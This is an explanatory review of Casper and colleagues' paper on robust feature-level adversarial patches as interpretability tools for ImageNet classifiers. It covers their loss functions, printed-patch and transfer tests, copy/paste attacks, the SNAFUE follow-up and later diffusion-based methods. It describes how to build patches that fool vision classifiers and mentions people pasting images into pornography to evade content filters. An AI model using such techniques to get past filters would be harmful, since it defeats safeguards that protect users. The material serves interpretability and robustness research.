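# Casper et al.'s "Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools" (NeurIPS 2022)

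## Why ordinary adversarial examples explain little about a classifier

*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* describes a way to fool image classifiers that people can learn from. Stephen Casper, Max Nadeau, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gabriel Kreiman, from MIT, Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital, presented it at NeurIPS in 2022. Most attacks on classifiers change an image's pixels in ways that look like noise. Casper et al. instead use an image-generating network to produce misleading features that people can describe, such as coloured balls or a bird. They claim that these features work across many images, even when printed, and that a person who studies them can predict new mistakes by the classifier. The claim about prediction is why the title calls them tools for interpretability, the study of what a neural network has learned and why it gives the outputs it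 does.

### Classifiers, adversarial examples and patches

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Researchers call that probability the classifier's confidence in the class. Most of the work discussed here uses the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These classes include "banana", "bee" and "great white shark". By default, Casper and colleagues attack ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer classifier.

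An adversarial example is an input that someone has made or altered so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method. The attacker starts from an image x₀, picks a wrong class c′ (the target class), and looks for an image x that makes the confidence f_c′(x) as high as possible while keeping the distance between x and x₀ under a small limit. An attacker with access to the network's weights can do this easily using the gradient, which gives how fast the confidence rises as each pixel changes. The attacker computes the gradient and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the confidence. The result, called a pixel-level adversary, looks to a person like the original picture, perhaps with some faint texture on top.

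It would be wrong to say that such a perturbation holds no information about the network. Close to x₀, as Liu and colleagues point out, the confidence in a class c is roughly linear:

f_c(x) ≈ f_c(x₀) + w_c · (x − x₀)

Here w_c is the gradient, which researchers use both to attack a network and to explain it, since a large entry marks a pixel that matters. But the approximation holds only near one image, and explanations from raw gradients tend to be noisy and unstable. They also contain nothing a person could describe in words. A standard ResNet50 input has about 150,000 values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), and nobody can work out which objects or settings the network will get wrong next from a list of 150,000 small changes. Casper and colleagues conclude that these attacks teach people little about the network beyond the fact that such attacks exist.

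An attack that works on many images at once is less narrow, but not necessarily easier to interpret. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a visible sticker instead of trying to hide the change. They optimized the sticker's pixels over many training images, at random positions, rotations and sizes, to maximize the average of log Pr(target class | image with sticker). The result is a universal patch, meaning one that works on any image. When they photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, VGG16, another ImageNet classifier, returned "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker on the table, it returned "toaster" with 99% confidence.

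The sticker worked far better than a pasted picture of a real toaster. Brown and colleagues suspect that a classifier which must give one label per picture learns to detect the most salient item, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. This explanation came from a pixel-level attack, but it applies to classifiers in general and doesn't show what this particular network associates with toasters. When Casper and colleagues used the same method to get bees classified as flies, the resulting patch had fine, busy patterns and no coherent object.

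### Describable and robust

Casper and colleagues therefore require that a person can describe the attack and that it is robust, meaning it still works when the background, position or viewing conditions change. They call an attack with both properties a feature-level adversary.

The attack is meant to help people form hypotheses about the network, such as "this classifier takes striped poles as a sign of a barbershop", so its result has to be something a person can describe. Anyone can check that hypothesis with photographs of striped poles, but if the result is noise, they don't know what photographs to look for.

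A description of why an attack works is more likely to be true if the attack is robust. When an attack works on one photograph, in one position, a person may name a feature as the cause, but the real cause could be an accident of how those pixels overlapped with that background. The description would then fail on the next image. If the same feature fools the network across hundreds of images, that should rule out most such accidents. Brown and colleagues' patch is robust in this sense but hard to describe, and ordinary small perturbations are neither robust nor describable. Even when a feature is both, the description could be wrong, because the feature might carry a hidden pixel pattern that actually fools the network. Casper et al. therefore test their descriptions with natural photographs.

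The idea has precedents in nature. The ringlet butterfly has spots on its wings that look like eyes and startle predators. Anybody can describe an eyespot, and the same spots work against many backgrounds. The mimic octopus imitates the banding of a sea snake but not its shape, and a ResNet50 labels a photograph of the octopus "sea snake". In *One Thing to Fool them All* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman report a confidence of 0.573 for that label and 0.052 for the runner-up, "night snake".

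This is a nice illustration but fairly weak evidence. It is a single photograph, and ImageNet has no octopus class, so none of the labels available to the network was correct. The ringlet butterfly and the peacock, which also has eyespots, would not have been useful tests because both are ImageNet classes, and a network trained on labelled peacocks has presumably learned eyespots as a peacock feature.

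### Earlier attacks through image generators

To produce describable features on purpose, an attacker needs something other than pixels to adjust, and an image generator provides it. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) sketches a common design in which a generator takes a random vector z and a class c and outputs an image, GAN(z, c). The generator is trained alongside a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator transforms the vector layer by layer, and the numbers at each stage are called latents. Training shapes the generator to turn latents into realistic pictures, so changing the latents usually changes the image's colours, textures or shapes.

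Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) had already attacked classifiers this way in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They searched a generator's latents for images of a chosen class that a classifier got wrong, and had people confirm that the images belonged to that class. The search is "unrestricted" because the images don't have to stay close to an original photograph. An image counts as adversarial if the classifier's label differs from a person's, a definition Casper and colleagues also adopt. But Song and colleagues aimed to get past defences against small perturbations. They worked with handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and celebrity faces (CelebA), and a digit classifier has few surprising behaviours to discover.

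### Earlier copy/paste attacks

A separate line of work had used interpretability to develop attacks. In a copy/paste attack, someone pastes one natural image into another and causes a misclassification they predicted.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, ran a million ImageNet images through a classifier called InceptionV1 and recorded activity inside its layers. They grouped similar records and, for each group, generated a picture of the kind of input that produces that activity. Arranged on a grid, these pictures form a map of a layer's features. They noticed something like the stitching on a baseball in the part of the map that separates "grey whale" from "great white shark". One detector seems to respond both to red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. So they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a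 grey whale, and the top label became "great white shark". A bigger baseball changed the label to "baseball". They tried sets of ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and the label changed to the target class in about 2 images in 5, or about 1 in 2 when they could choose the best corner and size.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, found the image regions where each neuron in a scene classifier was most active, then searched for a logical formula over labelled concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", that picked out nearly the same regions. The formula for one neuron, which an older one-word method had labelled "bullring", showed that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. The last layer's weights give each neuron's contribution to each class, so a person can tell which objects should push an image towards the wrong label.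 Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the formulas with free text, choosing the phrase d that best fits a neuron's active regions E relative to how common the phrase is (log p(d | E) − log p(d)). Casper and colleagues also list this method among those that have led to copy/paste attacks.

According to Casper and colleagues, an investigator using these neuron-based methods can describe neurons and see what turns up, but cannot search for a feature that will make the classifier mistake one given class for another. The atlas lets a person compare two classes, but they have to spot such a feature by eye, and Carter and colleagues themselves say that a more systematic search would probably need a different approach.

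### What the authors claim as new

Casper and colleagues list four differences between their work and earlier attacks that perturbed a generator's latents. They work at ImageNet scale, while the earlier attacks targeted small classifiers on simple datasets. They add loss terms that push the feature to look like something other than the target class, rather than relying on keeping the feature small or the image close to a harmless one. They test three ways of inserting a feature into an image. They also focus on interpretability.

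Of these differences from earlier work, scale and the disguise terms seem the most substantial. Having three ways to insert a feature matters less because Casper et al. find that one of them, the plain square patch, generally works best. The paper's orientation is not a technique, although it affects which experiments people run. Casper et al. separately claim that, unlike the copy/paste work, their search can aim at any target class while taking account of whatever set of source images the investigator chooses.

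They also compare their method with 29 rows of earlier attacks and natural mimics, on seven capabilities. Most of the column names are familiar by now. "Disguised" means visible but resembling something other than the target class, and "transfers" means that the attack also fools classifiers other than the one it was built on. Only their own row has a tick in every column. These are some of the closest rivals, including a 2021 method by Hu and colleagues that also works through generator latents:

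| | Targeted | Universal | Disguised | Physical | Transfers | Copy/paste | ImageNet scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Song and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Hu and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Carter and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mu and Andreas | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
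| Casper and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A "yes" here means only that someone has demonstrated the capability. Casper et al. note that two methods marked "yes" for the same capability may not be equally good at it. A full row of "yes" entries is therefore evidence of versatility, but a method with fewer could still be the better choice for a particular job.

Some of the crosses are also debatable. Brown et al. get a cross for disguise, but they made patches that resembled a tie-dyed peace sign and kept much of their effectiveness. The January 2022 version of Casper et al.'s paper mentions these patches. It also says that Hu et al. worked at ImageNet scale, but the final table gives them a cross for that.

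### From "One Thing to Fool them All" to the NeurIPS paper

The paper first appeared in October 2021 as *One Thing to Fool them All*, with a subtitle about generating "interpretable, universal, and physically-realizable" adversarial features. The January 2022 version, submitted to ICML, still had that title and three authors. Hadfield-Menell, whom they had thanked in an early version, became an author later.

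Casper et al. changed the paper's title from one about an attack to one about a tool, and rearranged the paper to match. The opening figure in the January version shows a printed picture of an owl beside a pair of jeans, which a ResNet50 labels a loggerhead turtle with 0.93 confidence. The NeurIPS version opens with a bee that the network labels a fly after someone pastes in a traffic light. Casper et al. also dropped their name for the method, "feature-fool attacks", and the new abstract presents the images as a practical way to find bugs in networks. Casper later urged interpretability research as a whole to meet a similar standard.

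The method hardly changed. Both versions use the same generator, three kinds of insertion and main loss terms, and the January text already has copy/paste attacks. So the new title mostly reflects a different view of what the work was good for.

In January, Casper et al. compared their printed patches with pixel-level patches made using Brown et al.'s method. The pixel-level patches did better, with a mean target-class confidence of 0.474 against 0.312. The NeurIPS text drops the comparison and reports only the 0.312. That omission would be hard to excuse in a paper about strong attacks, but it matters less in a paper about interpretability, because a stronger patch that nobody can describe is not much use for finding out what a network has learned.

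## How the adversarial features are made and how well they work

Casper and colleagues start with BigGAN, an existing generator that makes pictures of ImageNet classes. They leave its weights alone and train only a perturbation, δ, which changes the latents in one of its inner layers. They improve δ by running the same loop many times:

1. The generator turns the perturbed latents into a picture of a feature.
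2. The program picks a source image at random and inserts the feature, usually at a random position and with random distortions such as blur.
3. The classifier processes the combined image and returns its confidence in the target class.
4. The program computes how that confidence would change with each number in δ, and shifts δ slightly in the direction that raises it.

Feature-level attacks use the same gradient method as pixel-level attacks, but they pass the gradient back through the generator, so the picture can only change in ways the generator can produce.

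The source image and distortions change on every pass, so a δ that works only on one photograph or under one distortion will score badly on average. For patches, the distortions are colour changes, blur, noise, rotation and shifts of perspective, which imitate the variation in real viewing conditions.

### Patches, regions and generalized patches

In a patch attack, the program shrinks the generated picture to a square and pastes it into a natural photograph. The square covers 1/16 of the image, or 56 × 56 pixels in ResNet50's usual 224 × 224 input.

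A region attack works inside the generator, where each layer's latents form a grid with many channels at every point. The attack replaces a square block of this grid, across all channels, with learned values. The block covers an eighth of the layer and stays in the same place throughout training. The remaining layers then turn the altered grid into a complete image in which one area has changed, so the new feature can blend into its surroundings. Because the attack changes the generator's latents, the source images must themselves be generated.

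A generalized patch begins as a region attack. Casper and colleagues compare the altered image with the original, smooth the differences, and cut out the tenth of the image that changed most. They can paste this irregularly shaped patch into any image at any position. For both region and generalized patch attacks, they penalize the altered image for looking different from the original, and use only blur and mirror-image flips as distortions.

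Casper et al. also tried channel attacks, which change a quarter of a layer's channels across the whole image. These attacks mostly altered textures, and it was hard to make one that worked on multiple source classes.

### The loss

The program needs a single number to reduce. Equation 1 of the paper defines it:

min over δ of E₍ₓ,ₜ,ₗ₎ { L_x-ent[C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y_targ] + L_reg[A(x, δ, t, l)] }

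Here x is a source image, t is a distortion, and l is a position. E is the average over random choices of all three. A is the procedure that builds the image with the feature in it. C is the classifier under attack, and y_targ is the target class. L_reg is a penalty on the feature's appearance.

L_x-ent is the cross-entropy, which in this case is minus the natural logarithm of the target-class confidence. If a feature produces a confidence of 0.94 on one image and 0.66 on another, the losses are −ln 0.94 ≈ 0.06 and −ln 0.66 ≈ 0.42, and their average is 0.24. An image at 0.01 would have a loss of 4.6, as much as about 74 images at 0.94 combined. The average therefore depends mostly on the images where the feature fails. Turning a failure into a partial success lowers it far more than perfecting a success, which suits a search for universal features.

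Equation 2 gives the penalty on appearance:

L_reg(a) = λ₁ TV(a) + λ₂ L_logistic[D(P(a))] + λ₃ H[C′(P(a))] − λ₄ L_x-ent[C′(P(a)), y_targ]

In this formula, a is the finished adversarial image, P(a) is the feature cut out of it and resized, and the λs are the weights on the terms.

- TV(a) is the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Speckle has a high total variation and a smooth ball has a low one. Every attack in the paper includes this term.
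- D is BigGAN's discriminator, and its term is large when the discriminator rates the feature as fake. Reducing it should make the feature look more realistic.
- H is the entropy of the output of a second classifier, C′. It is 0 when C′ gives all its probability to one class, and ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 when C′ spreads it evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Reducing it pushes the feature to look like one definite thing.
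- The last term is the cross-entropy toward the target class again, but with a minus sign and for C′. It lowers the loss when C′ finds the target class unlikely.

The discriminator, entropy and final cross-entropy terms disguise the adversarial feature, and they are optional. The entropy term only requires the disguise to have some definite class, and training determines which one, such as a crane or an owl. Casper and colleagues say the disguise is meant less to fool people than to teach them which realistic features can cause a mistake.

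The two equations set conflicting requirements, since C must return the target class when the feature is in a photograph, but C′ must return a different class when it processes the feature alone. C and C′ can even be the same network, but the features were easier to interpret when C′ was a ResNet50 with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). A feature can satisfy both requirements by looking different at different sizes, since C processes it small and C′ processes it enlarged.

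### Comparing seven versions of the method

Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the patch attack to find out which parts of the method matter. One was the full method, and three each left out a single disguise term. Of the other three, one left out the generator, one left out all the disguise terms, and one left out both, which makes it the pixel-level method of Brown et al.

For each version, Casper et al. made universal patches with random target classes until they had 250 disguised ones. They counted a patch as disguised if the attacked network didn't label it as the target class when shown the patch alone. They then averaged each patch's target-class confidence over 100 source images.

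As a baseline, Casper et al. pasted shrunken natural pictures of the target class into images, which produced a mean target-class confidence of only 0.0024. Crops from the centre of such pictures produced 0.0018. An even spread over 1,000 classes would give 0.001, so pasting a small photograph of a fly into an image barely raises the network's confidence in "fly". Containing a picture of the target therefore isn't enough to explain why the trained patches work.

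Results varied widely within each version, largely because some target classes are easier to reach than others. Pixel-level patches like Brown et al.'s were the least effective of the seven versions, and only two versions were successfully disguised less often. This comparison appears to favor the generator, but I would be cautious about drawing conclusions from it.

The way the patches were selected may account for part of the gap. A pixel-level patch that pushes the network strongly towards "toaster" will often be labelled "toaster" on its own, and the comparison leaves out all such patches, which may well include the strongest pixel-level ones. That would fit the January 2022 result, in which pixel-level patches did better than feature-level ones when printed.

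In other cases a better disguise came at the cost of a weaker attack, and an experimenter can adjust the balance through the λs.

Casper and colleagues also estimated how realistic the patches looked, using the confidence of another classifier, Inception-v3, in the disguise class. The full method and the version without the discriminator term scored best. The discriminator term is meant only to improve realism, but it seems to have added little on this measure.

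### How good the disguises are

Casper and colleagues used neural networks for all of this scoring. They used the attacked ResNet50 to determine whether a patch counted as disguised, and Inception-v3 as a proxy for human judgments of realism. The only human assessment was their own. They found the full method's patches the best disguised and said that this was subjective.

Casper et al. also discuss a less successful patch. Its target class is "pufferfish", but it clearly shows a crane, and the network classifies it as a crane when it processes the patch as a full image. The patch also has some of a pufferfish's patterning and colouring. They suggest that the fine, crane-like details fade when the patch shrinks, which leaves the pufferfish-like ones more prominent, and that the attack may be exploiting this effect.

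This matters for interpretability even when nobody is trying to fool a person. Someone who studies the patch might conclude that the network confuses cranes with pufferfish, when it was actually responding to pufferfish colours.

Casper et al. accept that a patch isn't disguised to the extent that it resembles its target, but reply that the disguise class is generally much more prominent. They add that traces of a pufferfish are far easier to spot after being told to expect one. That is plausible, and could easily be tested by showing the patches to people who don't know the targets and asking what they see. Casper et al. report no such experiment, though they recommend studying human responses. They also reply that few attacks always succeed at ImageNet scale, so anyone optimizing for several goals at once should expect to discard some results.

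### Printed patches

For the physical test, Casper and colleagues made 100 new patches with the full method and printed the 10 with the highest mean target-class confidence. They photographed each beside nine objects: a backpack, a banana, a bath towel, a lemon, jeans, a spatula, sunglasses, toilet tissue and a toaster. The network had classified all nine correctly without a patch.

Over the 90 photographs, the mean target-class confidence was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. The mean fell by less than half from its digital value, which is good evidence that some of these features still work after being printed and photographed, as a fragile pixel pattern might not. However, the standard deviation was as large as the mean, so the results were very uneven. The 90 photographs also aren't independent, since they involve only 10 patches and nine objects.

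The 0.312 figure also covers only the best tenth of the patches, chosen by their digital performance, so a typical patch would probably do worse. Casper et al. list as a limitation that attacks succeed less often, take longer and need more screening when they must be universal, robust to distortions and disguised all at once. On their code page, they advise users to always run multiple trials.

Screening is less of a problem for a person looking for a network's faults, who can discard nine failed patches and study the tenth. The whole project took under 400 hours of computing, mostly on older graphics cards. Casper et al. expect that screening could become a bottleneck in large-scale adversarial training, which needs many examples.

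*AdvScene* (2026) proposes a stricter physical test because a finite set of photographs covers only some of the distances, angles and lighting in which a patch will be seen. The test keeps one patch fixed in a digital reconstruction of a real scene and varies the viewing conditions in a controlled way.

### Attacking an unseen network, and training against the attacks

All the attacks so far require the classifier's weights. To test whether an attack could work without the weights, Casper and colleagues trained patches and generalized patches against a group of seven other networks, then tried these patches on an ordinary ResNet50. Many failed, but a sizable fraction reached a mean target-class confidence above 0.1.

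That is 100 times what each class would get from an even spread, but it is often too low to make the target the top label. The group also included two adversarially trained ResNet50s, which share the design of the network under test. The experiment shows that transfer is possible, but a network with a less similar design might be harder to fool.

They also tested a defence. For each of five pairs of similar classes, they built sets of 1,024 images, split evenly between the two classes and between images with and without an adversarial change. The even split kept the network from using the mere presence of a patch as a clue. They then trained the network on these images as a two-class classifier. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points:

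| Class pair | Channel | Region | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great white shark / grey whale | 49 | 29 | 38 |
| Alligator / crocodile | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Lion / tiger | 29 | 28 | 63 |
| Frying pan / wok | 32 | 39 | 68 |
| Scuba diver / snorkel | 42 | 36 | 69 |
| Mean | 33 | 32 | 60 |

The mean gain overall is 42 points. The largest gains partly reflect how badly the network did beforehand. A gain of 69 points means it started at 31% accuracy or lower, when guessing would give 50%. The results suggest that networks can learn to resist these features, but choosing between two classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000. Each network also trained on the same kind of attack it faced in the test, so a new kind could still succeed.

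### Newer generators

Casper and colleagues expected the generator's quality and efficiency to ultimately limit their method, and recommended that future work use better generators. One of their later versions finetunes the generator instead of perturbing its latents. Other researchers have used diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. This has improved the images, but the results still depend on the generator.

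*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) is the closest in design to Casper et al.'s method. It describes natural-looking patches made by perturbing the latents of a frozen diffusion model, though for face recognition rather than ImageNet. The main ImageNet-scale methods from 2025 and 2026 do not insert a small, disguised, universal feature.

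In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) found that a better generator doesn't automatically produce better features. The obvious approach, adding the classifier's gradient to each diffusion step, fooled a ResNet50 99.6% of the time with random target classes, but the pictures hardly differed from those made without the gradient. Collins et al. suspect that the diffusion model keeps the picture realistic while the gradient pushes it towards the nearest misclassified image, which is usually only a tiny pixel change away, so the result is again a pixel-level adversary.

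They made two main changes. They averaged the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the picture, much as Casper et al. train under random distortions. They also steered the diffusion model with a text prompt naming both the true class and the target class. Inception-v3 then misclassified 60.1% of the pictures made against the ResNet50, up from 35.0% with the plain gradient.

Naming the target class in the prompt deliberately adds target-like features to the picture, which reveals the target. Arbitrary targets also still reduce image quality. Pictures with random targets had an Inception Score (higher is better) of 26.0, compared with 43.2 when the target was a class similar to the true one. Each picture took about 103 seconds to make.

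*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) optimizes the words of a prompt instead of latents, so that the diffusion model Stable Diffusion produces pictures that a classifier assigns to a chosen class. The words then help describe what the classifier responds to. For one adversarially trained ResNet50, none of the five most important features for "dog sled" included a sled.

The DEXTER paper also includes a study with 100 participants, whereas Casper et al. did not run a study with people. Participants compared generated pictures with the image areas the classifier relied on. They preferred DEXTER's pictures for matching context and meaning, and those of an earlier diffusion method for matching shape, texture and colour. DEXTER's search takes about 10 minutes per class. It finds what a classifier associates with a class in general, whereas Casper et al.'s method can look for a feature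 that makes the classifier mistake one particular class for another.

In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) attack a classifier without using its weights. A language model that can process images suggests edits to a photograph's background, weather, materials or colours, and an image editor makes them. The language model then proposes new edits based on how the classifier's confidences changed. With at most 100 tries per photograph, this method fooled a ResNet50 on 94.1% of images. Successful attacks took about nine tries on average.

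Each edit starts as a sentence, so it is easy to describe, and some edits work on more than one photograph. Song, Go and Jung found edits by attacking one classifier, Swin, then applied them to new photographs of the same classes and tested a different classifier, ResNet50. Its error rate was 49.5%, though that figure seems to include photographs it would have got wrong without the edits. The attack also counts any wrong label as a success, so an investigator can't use it to find out what would make a classifier mistake a bee for a fly. Song, Go and Jung used a language model and automatic image measures, not people, to assess whether the edits looked natural, and they note that the editor still limits the quality of the pictures.

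## Testing what an adversarial feature reveals by pasting in natural objects

Casper and colleagues caution that a patch may work through a hidden pattern rather than the feature a person recognises. Their patches that make the network classify bees as flies show colourful balls, but the optimization could have left another pattern in the balls that causes the misclassification. In that case, it would be wrong to conclude that the network treats a bee plus colourful balls as a fly. They write that coming up with an interpretation is easy, but showing that it leads to a useful understanding is harder.

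They solve this by turning the interpretation into a prediction about ordinary photographs. Nobody optimized a photograph of a traffic light to fool a ResNet50, so it is very unlikely to contain the hidden pattern. If pasting one into pictures of bees makes the network classify the pictures as "fly", then some visible feature of traffic lights must be responsible.

### From coloured circles to a traffic light

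The test has four steps:

1. Choose a source class and a target class, such as "bee" and "fly".
2. Train several adversarial features that work on any image of the source class.
3. Have a person look through them for a motif that resembles a natural object.
4. Paste photographs of that object into photographs of the source class, and check whether the network's confidence in the target class rises.

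Casper and colleagues left out the disguise terms in step 2, so the features could look like the target class. The paper's main evidence that its adversaries help people interpret a network therefore does not involve the disguises.

In the bee attack, the features contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. The network classified one photograph of a bee as "bee" with 55% confidence. Pasting in a traffic light made it classify the photograph as "fly" with 97% confidence. In another attack, pasting blue objects into photographs of Indian elephants raised the network's confidence in "African elephant".

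These attacks are more restricted than the patch attacks, since the attacker can use only real objects. People have already used similar attacks outside research, pasting smaller pictures into pornographic images to evade content filters.

### Why the source class matters

Optimizing an image to maximize a network's "fly" output is a simpler way to find out what the network associates with flies. The result is called a class impression. Casper and colleagues made six for each class in their attacks, as a baseline inspired by Carter and colleagues' activation atlas. They found only limited evidence of anything like a traffic light in the fly impressions, and the African elephant impressions were no bluer than the Indian ones.

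A class impression maximizes the network's confidence in "fly" from scratch, so it fills up with wings, legs and other fly features, most of which bees also have. A feature-level attack maximizes the same confidence averaged over photographs that already contain a bee. Adding more wings gains little there, so the optimization can concentrate on whatever moves the network from "bee" to "fly".

To check that the features depend on the source images, Casper et al. kept "fly" as the target and made "traffic light" the source. This changed the features, and they now pasted bees into photographs of traffic lights. They don't claim that these examples are necessarily adversarial, presumably because mistaking a bee for a fly is not very surprising. But one search started from bees and the other from traffic lights, and both led to a combination of the two, which suggests that the network responds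 to the combination and not just to traffic lights.

The comparison with class impressions is less conclusive than it seems. Casper et al. searched the impressions for traffic lights and blue objects, which their own method had already found. This tests whether class impressions would have led to the same attacks, but not whether they would have led to different attacks that work equally well. Casper et al. describe the two methods as comparable but not redundant, which seems right. Their method's advantage should be largest for similar classes, whose impressions share most of their features.

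### The bikini class and skin

Some associations are simpler and involve only the target class. Features trained to produce "barbershop" had the stripes of a barber's pole, which Casper and colleagues give as an example of a desirable association. Features trained to produce "bikini" showed a particular type of skin, which they describe as a socially harmful bias.

A network could plausibly learn this association from photographs of people in bikinis, and a filter or search engine built on that network could treat people differently because of their skin. But the only evidence here is the synthetic features. Casper et al. don't follow them up with a paste test, so their own doubt about hidden patterns still applies. They also acknowledge that ordinary feature visualization, like their method, can find what a network associates with a single class.

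### How much the four examples establish

For every attack except the one from traffic lights to flies, Casper and colleagues limited themselves to 10 natural patches. They pasted the chosen patch into 50 photographs of the source class and showed the 6 where the target-class confidence rose most. The average confidences they report are also for those 6 images, so a patch that worked on only 6 of the 50 photographs could look as good in the figure as one that worked on all 50.

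If a person finds a working object within 10 guesses, the adversarial features probably helped them choose it, unless pasting in almost any object would make the network classify the bee as a fly. That is possible, since the network was only 55% confident in the bee to begin with. A control with 10 unrelated objects would have helped to settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

The count of successes later fell from four to three, when Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) reported in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* that the examples meant to turn traffic lights into flies did not cause the intended misclassification. The original paper had already described its evaluation as a proof of concept and called for a more rigorous one. I think the examples show that this kind of prediction can succeed, which is more than most interpretability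 papers of the time attempted, but they don't show how often it does.

### SNAFUE: automating the search

The 2022 follow-up takes the person out of the search. Its method, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), replaces the step in which somebody looks at a synthetic patch and thinks of a traffic light. For each pair of classes it works as follows:

1. Train 30 synthetic patches and keep the 10 that fool the network best.
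2. Run these 10 patches and 265,457 natural images through the network, and record the latents in its second-to-last layer. An image's list of latents is called its embedding.
3. Compare every natural embedding u with every synthetic embedding v by their cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). None of these latents are negative, so the result runs from 0 (no active latents in common) to 1 (the same proportions throughout).
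4. Take the 300 natural images with the highest similarity to any synthetic patch, leaving out those for which the target class is among the network's top 10 labels.
5. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class, and keep the 10 that raise the target-class confidence most.

The natural images come from collections such as ImageNet's validation set and OpenSurfaces, a catalogue of surface textures. (The sizes the paper lists actually add up to 245,457.)

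Step 3 relies on the idea that two images with similar embeddings are similar to the network, even if a person wouldn't group them together. Before comparing embeddings, Casper and colleagues shrink the latents that vary a lot among the synthetic patches, which leaves more weight on what the patches share. They also scale each synthetic embedding by how well its patch worked. As they describe it, this scaling should do little except remove the weakest patch, because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length.

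The ranking saves computation. Pasting every natural image into 50 photographs would take about 13 million runs of the network for each pair of classes, while pasting only the 300 images selected by the ranking takes 15,000. The experimenter also has to embed the natural images only once, however many pairs are studied. Training the synthetic patches takes most of the remaining computation.

### What SNAFUE found

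Casper and colleagues knew of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers, three each from Carter and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues, and the feature-level paper. SNAFUE found working natural patches for all nine pairs of classes. In most cases these resembled the objects people had found by hand, and some were new. These tests used a ResNet18, a smaller relative of the ResNet50 in the feature-level paper, so at least some of these mistakes are probably not specific to one network.

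Among the other discoveries, pasting in cats makes the network misclassify envelopes as cartons, and pasting in young children makes it misclassify a bicycle built for two as a tricycle. Casper et al. attribute these errors to biases in the dataset. They think others come from how the network represents images. For example, black and white birds lead to the label "killer whale", and red and orange cars lead to "fiddler crab".

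Casper et al. then ran a much broader search. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they targeted the five classes that the network most often confuses with it. They tested 10 natural patches for each of the 5,000 pairs, or 50,000 in all. They defined a patch's success rate as the share of patched images that the network assigned to the target class, minus the share it assigned to that class without the patch. Of all the patches, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%. Counting only the best patch for each pair, 963 of 5,000 did.

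For comparison, they cut pieces from the centre of real target-class images, screened them in the same proportion, and found that 10.4% succeeded at least half the time. SNAFUE's patches did so less often, but a piece of a real fly pasted into a photograph of a bee contains part of a fly, so "fly" is hardly a mistake. SNAFUE discards any patch that the network associates with the target, so its patches mostly look like something else. They still did about two-thirds as well as the pieces of target-class images, which is a fairly good result.

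Easier conditions may explain why the control patches worked better here than similar crops did in the earlier paper, where the mean target-class confidence was only 0.0018. Here, the classes were similar, the experimenters kept only the best patches, and each patch covered about 15% of the image instead of 6%.

A more informative control would take 300 natural images chosen at random, apply the same exclusion rule and keep the best 10. That would separate the effect of the synthetic patches from the effect of the screening. In related experiments, Casper et al. found that screening more natural images improved the results, but training anywhere from 4 to 64 synthetic patches made little difference. They attribute the small difference to redundancy among the patches and warn that redundant patches may miss some weaknesses.

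### When the classes have little in common

SNAFUE did much worse between dissimilar classes. Because a driving system that fails to detect a pedestrian is dangerous, Casper and colleagues tried to make the network mistake images from 10 clothing classes, such as "jersey" and "suit", for 10 traffic-related classes, such as "street sign" and "fire engine". Only 1 of the 1,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half of the source images, though 54% fooled the network on at least one.

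The synthetic patches usually did succeed on more than half of the images. Casper et al. conclude that either SNAFUE or copy/paste attacks in general have a limitation here. Perhaps the right object exists but wasn't in the collection, or the ranking missed it. But we would also expect a large gap between synthetic and natural patches if synthetic patches between unrelated classes work partly through hidden patterns that no natural object has. Interpretations of these patches therefore warrant more scepticism than in the case of bees and flies.

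Even when natural patches work, they can be hard to interpret. Casper et al. list as one failure an attack from "redbone" to "vizsla", two dog breeds, where several patches share brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, any of which could be the cause. In an attack from hippopotamuses to Indian elephants, some patches showed African elephants, which the exclusion rule did not remove even though they plainly resemble the target.

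SNAFUE also needs a person to name what the 10 patches have in common. Casper et al. tried to automate this by captioning each patch with the BLIP model and asking ChatGPT to summarize the captions. The summaries were right about the cats and the children, and they mentioned the birds and cars but missed their colouring. A person was clearly better at the task. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), people used SNAFUE's patches to look for faults that had been planted in a network, so the right answer was known.

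### Automated searches since 2024

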